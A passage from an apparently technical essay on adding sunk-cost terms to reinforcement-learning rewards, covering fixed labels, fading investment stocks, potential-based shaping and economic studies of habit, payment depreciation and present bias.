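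A small experiment illustrates the resulting behaviour. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. The long path gives a reward of 1, and the short path gives 10, but to take the short path the agent must first push the person into the river. A standard agent does so. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, an agent with a fixed label won't waste money to raise its continuation bonus, but once K has risen for some other reason, it acts on the larger bonus.

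For sunk costs, the choice of default action can change the agent's behavior. If the default for Kawase and Nakayoshi's seller is to wait, the trainer computes the penalty for a sale on day t′ from the holding costs of someone who has waited until then, c(t′ − 1). The seller can't affect that number, so she has no incentive to control the stock. But the imputed stock grows with the date, so a later sale still carries a larger penalty, and she behaves exactly like an anticipating planner. If the default is to sell today, spending stops and the imputed stock stays constant, which restores the theorem.

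Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects. In their second experiment, simulated users became more interested in the articles a recommender showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained, though, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that the agent's unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm.

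K can fail this test badly, because any agent that works on a project raises K, even if it has no reason to. The planner in the project with the one-in-ten attempts never spends in order to raise its label, but each failed attempt raises it anyway, and the larger label leads to the next attempt.

The method also needs a correct causal diagram. The relevant arrows are easy to find if the designer wrote λK into the reward. They are harder to find for a reward model trained on human judgements, because its output may depend on signs of past investment, such as a progress report or the length of a work log. Fixing K alone would leave those paths open.

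Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, because the robust state in the next period passes on the action's effect along two routes, one that the method keeps and one that it cuts. The trainer needs to know how the project would develop after the agent's action and what the delicate state would have been after the default, with the same chance events in both cases, but a real project runs only once. In a simulator, the trainer can rerun the project with the same random draws. Otherwise, the trainer must rely on further assumptions.

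A sunk cost is unusually easy to treat as a fixed label. K doesn't affect how the project develops, so the trainer can replace it in the reward without working out a different course of events. Freezing K at today's value requires no counterfactual, because that value is known. A trainer who instead imputes K from a default policy needs a simulator if that policy's costs depend on chance.

### Internal and external habit

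Economists have long studied the difference between taking a stock as given and foreseeing one's effect on it. In models of *habit formation*, a person's satisfaction depends on how far consumption exceeds a habit level, which is a weighted sum of past consumption. *On the equivalence of internal and external habit formation models* (Augeraud-Veron, Bambi and Gozzi, 2014) describes the two standard versions. An *internal* habit depends on the person's own past consumption, and she allows for this when she plans. An *external* habit depends on average consumption in the whole economy, which she takes as given because no individual noticeably affects it. *Dual Formulation of the Optimal Consumption problem with Multiplicative Habit Formation* (2025) combines the two using a parameter that sets the weight of the person's own past consumption. When the parameter is zero, the habit is external.

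An external habit resembles a fixed label and an internal habit resembles anticipation, but habit affects these consumers' welfare, while a sunk-cost term doesn't count in base return. A person who ignores her effect on everyone's habit therefore makes others worse off, so foresight is the right benchmark for habit. Foresight about a sunk-cost term is instead a source of error.

Sometimes the difference does not affect the policy. Augeraud-Veron and colleagues prove that internal and external habits lead to the same policy in a growth model with linear production, provided that satisfaction depends on consumption minus habit in a particular way. This holds for habits of any strength, persistence and length of memory. The seller with a sunk-cost penalty, however, accepts lower offers if she anticipates than she does under a fixed label.

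Treating the past as fixed can also matter a great deal. Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2009), in *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation*, study a well-known finance model of external habit. They calculate that if a government made everyone consume 10% less for one month a year, welfare would rise as much as if consumption rose permanently by nearly 16%. Individuals would never choose to do this, because each takes the habit as given. Campbell and Cochrane (2015), in *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction*, reply that the result depends on how the continuous-time model is converted into separate periods, and that other conversions overturn it without changing what the model implies about asset prices.

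An agent that foresees its effect on K could exploit the same kind of detail. For example, if the program updates K only at the end of each month, the agent may gain by shifting its spending across that date. A fixed-label planner ignores such opportunities, as the consumers do.

### Plans that change with the label

Even with a fixed label, the agent still treats past spending as a reason to continue now, unless equal charges on later exits offset this distortion. The reason gets stronger as K grows, so a plan that looked best under an earlier label may no longer look best under the current one.

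In *Here, there and everywhere*, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026) analyse this kind of inconsistency in general. In their model, the objective contains the current state as a parameter, which the agent resets to the new state each time it reconsiders. Its goals therefore change over time even if it discounts the future in the standard way. They distinguish three agents. The first makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. The second makes a new plan at every moment as if that plan were final. The third chooses a policy that its later selves will have no reason to abandon.

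The three agents behave differently in the slot machine with λ = 1 and a charge on every ending without a prize. At the start K is zero, and the best plan is to play once and stop. The agent that keeps to this plan earns 1/3 on average. The agent that replans has K = 3 after a loss, so it plays again and averages −1/9. The agent that allows for its later selves foresees that it would play a second round, so it declines to start and earns 0.

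People show a similar pattern when they misjudge how their tastes will change. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) models people who exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. If these people form habits, they consume too much early in life, and as time passes they consume more and save less than they had planned. At each point they plan as if their habits will stay close to what they are today, much as a fixed-label planner plans as if K will keep today's value.

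A designer can avoid the revisions by setting the label at the start of the project and never updating it, which keeps the agent's goals the same throughout. But on a project that starts from nothing, the label is zero and the term has no effect. On an inherited project, the agent has a constant bias towards finishing. If the designer instead updates the label and puts the same penalty on every exit, with no discounting and a deadline, the agent's plans are consistent and it loses no base return, but the term never changes a decision.

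## Letting past investment fade over time

A fixed label stops an agent from spending money to change its sunk-cost term, but every cost it pays still raises the label it will use next. In a long project K, the running total of past investment, can therefore grow without limit, and the bias grows with it. A designer can limit both by letting old spending fade:

K′ = δK + c

The *retention rate* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that survives one period. With δ = 1 nothing fades, as in all the examples so far. With δ = 0.9, an investment of 100 counts as 100 in the period after the agent makes it, then as 90, then as 81. It loses half its weight in between six and seven periods.

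δ applies only to past spending, though it is easily confused with the discount factor γ, which applies only to future rewards. An agent with γ = 0 ignores everything after today, but money it spent years ago can still bias its choice. If δ = 0, the agent counts only last period's spending, however far ahead it plans.

If no period costs more than m and K starts at zero, the stock always stays below

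m + δm + δ²m + … = m / (1 − δ)

At δ = 0.9 this is ten times the largest cost. The sunk-cost term then never exceeds B = λm / (1 − δ), so the general loss bound 2B / (1 − γ) is finite even for an agent that never stops. With λ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and m = 1, it comes to 100. For a continuation bonus we can do better by adding up the most that an agent can collect from K = 0, which is

λmγ / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γδ) ]

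or about 45. Without fading the same sum was 495.

A limit on spending per period ensures that the problem has a solution, even if past investment never fades. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2020) gives conditions under which a Bellman equation has a solution. (Its discount function δ corresponds to γ here.) Under some continuity conditions, bounded rewards guarantee a unique solution and a best policy that depends only on the current state. Unbounded rewards require a weight function that grows at least as fast as the rewards but, under ordinary discounting, by an average factor of less than 1/γ per period. If K never fades and costs are at most m per period, M + K is a suitable weight function once M is large enough (above 99m for γ = 0.99). Fading reduces how far the solution can be from the best policy for the base problem.

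### Wasting money for the bonus

A continuation bonus without fading can make waste profitable. With fading, a wasted unit adds 1 to the next period's stock, δ to the one after, then δ², and so on. If the agent continues for ever, the extra bonuses are worth

λγ + λγ²δ + λγ³δ² + … = λγ / (1 − γδ)

With λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this falls from 4.95 at δ = 1 to 0.45 at δ = 0.9. Waste pays only if the result is above 1, which requires

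δ > 1/γ − λ

or about 0.96 here. A designer who doesn't know how far ahead the agent will look can keep λ below 1 − δ, which rules out waste for every γ.

| δ | Periods for a cost to fade by half | Limit of the stock at a cost of 1 per period | Bonus at that stock | Value of a wasted unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | None | No limit | 4.95 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 50 | 2.50 | 1.66 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
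| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Even when pure waste no longer increases the agent's reward, the agent still undercounts costs. At δ = 0.9, an agent that expects to continue indefinitely counts each unit of cost as 1 − 0.45, or about 0.55. Suppose it can pay 2 more for a better component that brings an immediate extra benefit of 1.5. The component isn't worth the extra cost, but the agent counts that cost as about 1.09 and buys the component.

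### The bias that remains

Suppose a project costs c in every period. At δ = 0.9, the stock settles at 10c, where the c lost to fading each period offsets the new cost, and the bonus settles at 0.5c. An agent that has worked on the project for a long time will therefore continue as long as the project returns at least 0.5c per period, even though continuing is worthwhile only if the return is at least c. If the return is 0.6c, the agent loses 0.4c per period, or 40c in discounted terms if it continues forever. Without fading, the bonus alone would cover the cost after 20 periods, so the agent would continue even if the project returned nothing.

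An agent that starts from K = 0 needs a slightly higher return, at least 0.55c, to accept a new project, because the bonus takes time to build up. Returns between 0.5c and 0.55c are too low for the agent to start a project, but high enough for it to continue one whose return has declined to that level.

The settled bonus depends on λ/(1 − δ), so a designer who makes past investment fade faster but raises λ in proportion to 1 − δ restores the original bias. For example, at δ = 0.5, λ = 0.25 again gives a bonus of 0.5c.

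The condition λ < 1 − δ also limits how much a present-only planner can waste under a quit charge. In the worst dead end, each move invests another λK. With fading, this multiplies the stock K by δ + λ instead of 1 + λ. If δ + λ is below 1, the stock shrinks, and the total waste from that point can't exceed λK / (1 − δ − λ). With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the stock still grows by 40% per move.

Fast fading can stop Kawase and Nakayoshi's seller from demanding more than any buyer will offer. Offers again lie anywhere between 0 and 8, waiting costs 1 per day, λ is 1 and there is no deadline. The present-only seller, whose expected profit was minus infinity without fading, demands 4 + K. Her demand stays below 8 for ever only if K stays below 4, which requires δ to be at most 0.75. At δ = 0.9, fading gives her only one more day on which a sale is possible. At δ = 0.5, her demand rises from 4 towards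 6 and she always sells eventually, with an expected profit of 4.74, compared with 5 for an unbiased seller.

The anticipating seller gains from fading too. Waiting from day t to the next raises her penalty by λcδ^(t−1), so she acts as if that day's holding cost were

c(1 + λδ^(t−1))

On the first day she sees the cost as doubled, just as she did without fading. Later the stock levels off and waiting hardly changes it, so she comes to behave like an unbiased seller.

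Fading can also make up for a weakness of the fixed label. In the earlier project, the prize is 10, each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, the first attempt costs 1, and each later one costs 10% more. With λ = 1, the fixed-label planner kept trying and lost 90 on average. At δ = 0.9, the planner's stock after two failures is 0.9 × 1 + 1.1 = 2, so it values another attempt at 1.20. It stops because that attempt costs 1.21, and its average loss is 0.09. But the costs in that example were chosen to exploit a stock that never fades. If the attempts instead cost 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 and so on, a planner with δ = 0.9 that breaks ties in favour of continuing never gives up, and it loses 9 on average.

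### Waiting for the charge to fade

Under a quit charge, fading creates a new reason to delay. The agent can leave more cheaply next period, provided that keeping the project alive costs little. If that cost is m per period, one more period of waiting pays when

λK(1 − γδ) > m(1 + γλ)

The left side is the fall in the present value of the charge on the old stock. The right side is the cost of waiting plus the charge on that new spending.

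The earlier agent, which has spent 100 on a dead project with λ = 0.5 and m = 3, would quit at once without discounting or fading. With δ = 0.9 and no discounting, it waits two periods while the stock falls from 100 to 93 and then to 86.7. It spends 6 to reduce the charge by 6.65.

With γ = 0.9, the agent waits 15 periods, until the stock falls below about 46, and gives up 23.8 in base return. Without fading, it never quits and gives up 30. Fading therefore reduces the loss here, but if the agent doesn't discount, fading causes a loss that wouldn't otherwise occur. If the project costs nothing to keep open, the agent never needs to quit formally, but the open project may still be a problem for an organisation that needs the staff or machines for something else.

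Recent spending also counts most, so fading helps least when bad news comes soon after a large outlay. For example, a company may get the results of a drug trial just after paying for it. At δ = 0.9, a total outlay of 100 leaves a stock of 100 if it was all paid last period, 65 if it was paid in equal amounts over the last ten periods, and 39 if it was all paid ten periods ago. Fading changes nothing for the firm with the two-period product, because its only outlay is one period old when the news arrives.

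### What the agent can forget

The agent must still observe K, but it needs no other record of past costs. Other ways of fading need more memory. For example, if each cost loses weight in equal steps and disappears after 48 periods, the agent must know when it paid each one.

An agent that sees only the last n costs can still estimate K well. Expanding the update rule n times gives

K_t = c_{t−1} + δc_{t−2} + … + δ^(n−1) c_{t−n} + δ^n K_{t−n}

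Ignoring investments older than n steps changes the stock K by at most δ^n times its largest possible value. For costs of at most 1, δ = 0.9 and n = 50, this error is about 0.05. With λ = 0.05, the error in the bonus is less than 0.003 per period, and an agent that plans with the shortened history comes within 0.26 of the best total reward at γ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99, the agent would need about 750 steps of history to estimate K as accurately, and at δ = 1 no fixed number of steps is enough.

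Fading makes a table of values slightly harder to build, because whole-number costs no longer give whole-number stocks. The designer has to round the stock K, but the rounding errors fade too. If the program rounds down to a multiple of h after every step, the rounded stock is never more than h / (1 − δ) below the true one, however long the project lasts.

### Fading in people

A designer who wants the reward to copy human preferences might choose a fading stock because the effect of sunk costs on people seems to weaken with time, as it did over Arkes and Blumer's theatre season. Gourville and Soman (1998), in *Payment Depreciation*, proposed that people gradually get used to a cost after paying it, so it has less influence on whether they use what they bought. They reported support for this in experiments on purchases paid for well before the benefit.

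They also studied members of an athletic club who paid for a year's membership in two instalments, six months apart. *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* (Ho, Png and Reza, 2017) recounts that members came most often in the month they paid and less often in each month after that. A fading stock would produce this pattern, since each instalment raises the stock, which then declines. But a bill also reminds people that they belong to the club, and attendance figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

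Wilson Quarterly's *Feel the Pain* summarises a later article in which Gourville and Soman compared ways of paying. Health-club members who paid annually exercised a lot at first and then less, while those who paid monthly came more regularly. At a Shakespeare festival, people who bought a ticket for a single play missed less than 1% of performances, while those who paid in advance for all four missed 21.5%. This is weak evidence for fading, because a package also hides the price of each play, and people who buy single tickets can choose the plays they most want to see.

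A similar effect may occur before people spend any money. Choe and Kan (2021), in *Budget Depreciation*, argue that people who set a budget long before a purchase get used to the amount and become more willing to overspend. This suggests that people adapt to sums of money in general, though it isn't a sunk-cost effect.

Ho and colleagues provide the most detailed estimates. To own a car in Singapore, a buyer needs a ten-year certificate, whose price the government sets by auction twice a month, and must pay a large registration fee. The buyer immediately loses part of both payments. These sunk costs averaged about S$17,000 on cars with an average price of S$177,000, and changed over time with the auctions and the government's rules. The researchers had odometer readings from 45,195 service visits by 8,264 cars of one brand, sold between 2000 and 2013.

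In their model, a driver feels a burden from the sunk cost, and every kilometre she drives reduces it for the rest of a fixed period. Driving earlier reduces the burden for more months, so the extra driving is greatest at first and falls linearly to zero. They tried periods from 24 to 72 months, and 48 months fitted best. With that period, each additional S$10,000 of sunk cost adds about 85 kilometres of driving in the first month and 42 in the 25th.

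The estimated elasticity is 0.048 (standard error 0.016), so a 1% higher sunk cost goes with about 0.05% more driving. Ho and colleagues apply this elasticity to a S$13,038 rise in sunk cost between 2009 and 2013, a 116% increase from a low starting point, and calculate that it would add 86 kilometres a month, or 5.6%. Their fitted straight line gives a smaller average of about 57 kilometres over the four years.

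Buyers chose their cars, so people who planned to drive a lot may have been more willing to pay a high price. Ho and colleagues address this by comparing changes in each car's use over time. They also test whether driving falls faster when the sunk cost was higher, which buyers' choice of car need not cause on its own. In a smaller sample of 962 cars in Hong Kong, the effect lasted a shorter time, with 20 months fitting best. The government there doesn't set an explicit sunk cost, so the researchers had to use the retail price. They also cite field experiments in Zambia and Kenya in which random discounts on a water treatment and on bed nets had no clear effect on use.

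None of this evidence specifically supports a constant δ. A geometric fade that reached halfway after 24 months, as in the Singapore estimate, would have a δ of about 0.97 per month. If λ were 0.05 and γ 0.99 per month, that fade would be too slow to stop an agent from wasting money for the bonus. In the Singapore model, the burden falls because the driver uses the car. If that is right, a stock that fades with time alone does not reproduce the human effect, since a car left in a garage for a year would lose none of its influence.

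### Phasing out the term during training

A designer may want the sunk-cost term only as a training aid, for example to keep an agent from abandoning long projects before it has seen one succeed. The designer can then lower the weight λ to zero during training, so that only the base reward is left at the end. Fading instead uses the retention rate δ, which determines how past costs count within one project and stays in the reward permanently.

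For Q-learning with a table, reducing λ to zero restores the best policy if the agent keeps exploring afterward and the step sizes stay large enough. The convergence guarantee holds for any starting estimates, including those left over from the biased reward.

If exploration has stopped, the result depends on the form of the term. In the slot machine example with λ = 1/3, an agent trained on a continuation bonus plays again after a loss because it values the second round at 1/3. Once the bonus is gone, this overestimate keeps it playing until it learns that the second round is worth −2/3, and it then quits after a loss. An agent trained on a charge for voluntary quitting values the first round at −1/9 and never plays. It gets no new experience of the machine, so it keeps declining a game worth 1/3 after the charge is gone.

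The step sizes can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the agent uses a step size of 1/n for its n-th update, which makes each estimate the average of everything it has seen. If it has quit after a loss 1,000 times and been charged 1 each time, its estimate for quitting is −1. It must then quit another 500 times without the charge before the estimate rises to −2/3, the value of playing again. After 9,000 quits without the charge, the estimate is still −0.1. A neural network that chooses actions at random may take even longer to adjust, because it will rarely try quitting if training has reduced the probability of that action to one in a million.

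The weight λ doesn't have to reach zero. In the slot machine, any λ below 1/6 was small enough. More generally, suppose the best action in every state has a base return at least g higher than the next best. A continuation bonus raises the value of any action by at most λ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible stock, so the policy is correct once that amount is below g. With g = 1, γ = 0.99 and a largest stock of 10, any λ below 0.001 is small enough. This calculation only works if the stock K has a limit, which fading provides.

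The schedule for λ should depend on the stage of training, not on how far the agent is into a project. If λ falls during a project, the decline is part of the reward, and an agent under a quit charge can learn to delay quitting until λ is lower. The agent also needs to train in states with large K after λ has fallen. Once it has learned to stop earlier, it seldom reaches those states, so its old estimates for them can persist unless the designer starts some training episodes there.

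## Replacing the term with something that belongs in the problem

A fixed label and a fading stock both limit the harm done by the sunk-cost term but leave it in the reward. A designer can often remove the term by working out why it was wanted and meeting that need another way. The designer may have included it because past investment carries information, because the agent changes course too often or gives up before it has learned what finishing is worth, or to offset another weakness, such as impatience. Each of these aims has a replacement that leaves the Bellman equation for the base problem intact. Replacing the term is harder when the designer thinks past effort should count for its own sake, because the dispute is then about which problem is the base problem.

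### When the past is informative

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people often have good reason to respond to sunk costs. Past spending may be informative, reversing course may damage a reputation, and money or time may be short. Each of these reasons concerns the future, so the designer can put it into the problem directly.

Past investment can carry information about how much work remains. For example, a project might need 5 steps that cost 1 each and then pay 3.5, with no discounting. It isn't worth starting, because 3.5 − 5 = −1.5. After 2 steps only 3 remain, so finishing is worth 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. An agent at that point should finish, and it might have started because the prize was 6 at the time. Its past investment K is 2, but the reason to continue is that only 3 steps remain, which the state s already includes.

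If the agent can't see how many steps remain, it can sometimes use the time it has spent to estimate them. Suppose that a project is equally likely to need 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps. The agent first expects to need 3. If the project isn't complete after 2 steps, the total must be 3, 4 or 5, so the agent expects to need only 2 more. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) summarises a model of this kind by McAfee and colleagues, in which the remaining cost is probably low when a large investment has failed to complete a project. This inference depends on how the chance of completion is assumed to change over time. If each step has a one-in-five chance of being the last, regardless of how many came before, the agent always expects to need 5 more, and the time spent doesn't improve its estimate.

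Repeated failure can point the other way. Suppose that a project is either workable, in which case each attempt succeeds half the time, or hopeless. Both are equally likely at first, an attempt costs 1, and success pays 8. Let p be the probability that the project is workable. After a failed attempt, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

p′ = ½p / (1 − ½p)

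so p falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/5. The Bellman equation has p as its state:

V(p) = max { 0, −1 + ½p · 8 + (1 − ½p) V(p′) }

The first attempt is worth 1 by itself, the second 1/3, and the third −0.2. Later attempts are worth even less, so the agent should stop after two failures.

Both agents have spent 2 by the time they decide, but the agent with the five-step project should continue and the agent with two failures should stop, so K alone can't determine the right choice. A quit charge favours continuing in both cases, and with λ above 0.1 it would make a present-only planner take the third attempt. The value of p depends on the number of failures, not on how much they cost. If each attempt had cost 2, K would be 4 but the evidence would be the same.

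Experts make this kind of inference. Baliga and Ely cite a survey that asked petroleum geologists whether to continue an exploration project after one to four dry wells. The more dry wells there had been, the less willing they were to go on.

Tight budgets and reputation require other additions. If a firm has a budget of 10 and has spent 8 on a project that needs 2 more and will pay 4, it should finish, even if a better project would cost 5 and pay 9, because it can't afford the better one. With a fresh budget, it should switch. The state should therefore include the money left. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) describes a manager who buys production equipment, soon learns of cheaper equipment that does the same job, and refuses to switch. The paper explains the refusal by the harm a reversal can do to the manager's reputation when others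 know less than he does. The reward should include any loss of trust that the designer's organisation would suffer by reversing. But if only the manager would lose, the designer has no reason to teach an agent to imitate him.

### Sunk costs as a memory aid

Baliga and Ely argue that sunk costs can stand in for information the decision-maker has forgotten. An investor learns a project's expected value X and the cost of starting it. If he starts, he later learns the cost of completing it, but by then he has forgotten X and remembers only what he paid. He can still infer that he wouldn't have paid a high price to start unless X was high. He should therefore complete the project if the completion cost is at most the average X among projects he would have started at that price.

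Suppose that X and the completion cost are both equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 96. Baliga and Ely's equations then give these thresholds:

| Cost of starting | Lowest X worth starting | Highest completion cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 48 | 72 |
| 20 | 64 | 80 |

Take a project with X = 76 that turns out to cost 78 to complete. An investor who paid 20 to start it will finish, and one who paid 9 will drop it. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding when they knew it would lose money. An investor who remembered X would drop the project in both cases, since 78 is more than 76. The forgetful investor makes mistakes like this by following his rule, but it is the best he can do with what he remembers.

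The effect can reverse if projects that are expensive to start also tend to be less profitable in the long run, because a high starting cost is then bad news about X. Baliga and Ely prove that either effect can dominate.

Their experiment partially supports the theory. Participants learned a project's payoff and starting cost, and later the cost of completing it, which was unrelated to the starting cost. When participants could see all the numbers throughout, they were less likely to complete projects that had been expensive to start, as if they were adding the old cost to the new one. When they had to remember the payoff, they were on average roughly 20–30% more likely to complete projects with a high starting cost. The theory predicts the second result but doesn't directly predict the first, because participants who could see the payoff had nothing to infer. Baliga and Ely suggest that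 these participants may have applied a habit from ordinary life, where an expensive start often means further overruns.

A designer can usually avoid this problem by storing the forecast. When X is on record, K adds no information, and the agent should complete the project if the completion cost is at most X. If the record is lost, as when an agent takes over a project with no paperwork, the agent should use K as evidence about X, but it still doesn't need a reward for having spent the money.

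### When the agent changes course too often

An agent that switches between projects whenever one looks slightly better may finish none of them. A continuation bonus makes it steadier, but the effect grows with K, so the agent becomes harder to move the longer it has been at work. The better remedy is to charge it what switching really costs, such as the time to set up new equipment or to relearn a task. If it is working on project i and moves to project j, the reward becomes

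r(s, a) − κ(i, j)

where κ(i, j) is the cost of that move. The state must include the current project, but it doesn't need K.

Suppose that the switching cost κ is 3, that there is no discounting, and that another project will return 1 more per period than the current one for a while, after which the two will be equally good. Switching is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts more than three periods, so the agent switches for a five-period advantage but not for a two-period one, whether it has spent 10 or 10,000 on its current project. The future cost of switching can keep it in a project that it might not choose from scratch, which can look like attachment to past spending.

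Setting the charge above the true cost to get more steadiness would also be an error in the reward, though a milder one than a bonus that grows with K. As shown earlier, an agent trained on the total reward gives up base return only if it gains at least as much from the added term. If the charge is too high by e, the agent can gain at most e for each switch that the best policy makes, so its loss is at most e times the expected discounted number of those switches. For example, if the charge is 4 instead of 3 and the best policy switches twice, the loss can't exceed 2.

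If the agent switches because its value estimates are noisy, including the true switching cost in the reward will prevent some of the switches but leave the estimates noisy. Collecting more data or averaging recent estimates reduces the noise.

### When the term is a training aid

The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that sunk-cost bias may be useful to individuals because it encourages learning. A designer might want an artificial agent to persist for the same reason, since an agent that quits every long project early never learns what finishing is worth. The designer can encourage persistence with a form of added reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

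Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can safely add the discounted change in a potential, which is a score Φ attached to each state. Write x for the pair (s, K). The added reward for a step from x to x′ is

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

Over T steps, the agent collects

[ γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀) ] + γ [ γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁) ] + … + γ^(T−1) [ γΦ(x_T) − Φ(x_{T−1}) ]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(x₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(x₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last, which leaves

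γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

The starting potential Φ(x₀) is the same for every policy. The discounted final potential, γᵀΦ(x_T), is zero if Φ is zero wherever an episode can end. If the project never ends, this term approaches zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded or grows at most in proportion to time, as λK does when spending per period has a limit. In either case, every policy's return shifts by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same.

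In each state, the value of every action also shifts by the same amount. The best achievable value of action a in state x becomes Q(x, a) − Φ(x), according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper warns against the stronger claim that going round in a circle earns no added reward. If γ = 0.9 and Φ is −10 in every unfinished state, each step that doesn't end the project earns an added reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Ending the project earns an added 10, but each step of delay reduces the discounted value of that reward by exactly as much as the step itself adds. The discounted total of the added rewards is therefore 10 whenever the agent finishes.

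Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can produce a worse policy in some problem, unless the designer knows more about how the problem works. The chapter *Reward Shaping* traces the main result to Porteus in 1975 and notes a later extension to potentials that change over time. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a proof for potentials that depend on the whole history of states. A potential based on K is a simple case, since K is already part of x.

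### A harmless quit charge

A quit charge isn't a change in potential, but two additions turn it into one. Let Φ be λK while the project is open and 0 once it has ended, and suppose that there is no discounting. The added reward is then

- λ(K + c) − λK = λc for a period of work that costs c
- 0 − λK = −λK for quitting
- 0 − λK = −λK for stopping with a finished product

So the agent earns λ for each unit it invests and loses λK at the end, whether it completes or quits. If it starts from K = 0, this loss equals the total it earned for investing. As shown earlier, the quit charge alone is equivalent to multiplying every cost by 1 + λ and refunding λK on completion. Earning λ per unit cancels the increase in costs, and the charge on completion cancels the refund.

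With discounting, the reward for a period of work becomes

γλ(K + c) − λK = γλc − (1 − γ)λK

The agent receives slightly less reward for each new unit of investment and a penalty at each step for the units it has already invested. Without that penalty, it could increase its return by keeping the reward it has collected and delaying the deduction.

In the two-period product example with λ = 0.5 and only a quit charge, the firm never started, because it foresaw the charge of 1.5 after bad news. Under the full scheme, its first period of work earns it an added reward of 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35. After bad news, quitting costs 1.5. Finishing earns 1.2 now and costs 3 next period, for a discounted total of −1.5 as well. Quitting is therefore better than finishing by 1.2, just as it would be without any added reward, and the firm quits. At the outset, the 1.35 exactly offsets the discounted charge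 of 1.5 that the firm will pay whatever happens, so the product is again worth 0.51 and the firm starts.

The scheme doesn't make the agent more persistent once it has learned the best policy, but it can influence what the agent tries while it is learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ. Suppose K is 10, λ is 0.5, and the agent would otherwise start with estimates of zero. Its estimates for quitting and for continuing both begin at 5. If it tries quitting, it learns at once that quitting yields nothing. If it tries continuing at a cost of 1, it reaches a state with an estimate of 5.5, so continuing still looks worth 4.5. The agent will tend to keep going until experience lowers the later estimates.

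K is a rather poor choice of potential for that purpose. Of two unfinished projects, it gives the higher starting estimate to the one on which more money has been spent, even if that project is further from completion. A rough guess at the project's value V(s) would work better. If Φ were exactly V, every best action would have a value of zero and every other action a negative value, so the agent could tell good steps from bad ones without looking ahead.

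The guarantee is also easy to lose at the end of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a non-zero potential in the last state biases the total return. Training programs often cut episodes off at a time limit, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the leftover amount γ^T Φ(x_T) then depends on the agent's final state, and therefore on its policy. With Φ = λK and no discounting, an agent that reaches the time limit with its project open keeps λ for each unit it has spent. At λ = 0.5, this halves every cost, and above λ = 1 the agent gains reward even from spending that achieves nothing. The usual fix, described in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), is to set the potential to zero at the last step, so that the charge applies whether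 or not the agent has finished.

Finally, the agent must count later rewards and penalties when it chooses. A planner that counts only the immediate ones adds λc for continuing and subtracts λK for quitting. This favours continuing by λ(K + c), a larger bias than the quitting penalty alone would cause.

### Making up for impatience

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1993 that people can use their concern for sunk costs to resist temptation. Someone who expects to skip the gym can buy an expensive membership, knowing he will hate to waste it. Steele (*Nozick on Sunk Costs*, 1996) replies that Nozick's arguments don't undermine the economists' doctrine that decisions should ignore sunk costs. The gym example is at least compatible with that doctrine at the moment of purchase, because the buyer hasn't yet paid and is choosing the price for its future effect.

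Hong and Zhao (2015), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device*, go further and derive the concern for sunk costs from two other weaknesses, forgetfulness and *present bias*. A person with present bias multiplies every future payoff by the same factor β, which is below 1. Today, she applies β to both a cost due next year and a reward due the year after, so she weighs them fairly against each other. Next year, the cost is immediate and she applies β only to the reward, so she gives up too easily.

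Their model runs as follows.

1. A person has already started a project and learns how likely it is to succeed. She may then take a costly action that leaves a visible trace, although it does nothing for the project. Hong and Zhao's examples include a gangster's tattoo and a couple's wedding photographs. The action costs her less if her chances are good.
2. Later she has forgotten her chances but can see the trace. She learns the cost of completing the project and decides whether to pay it.
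3. If she completed the project and it succeeds, she receives the prize.

Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of success is either 40% or 80%, β is one half, and the cost of completion is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. From her first point of view, she should pay up to 40 with the lower chance and up to 80 with the higher. When the time comes, she will pay at most half as much, 20 or 40, and only if she judges her chances correctly.

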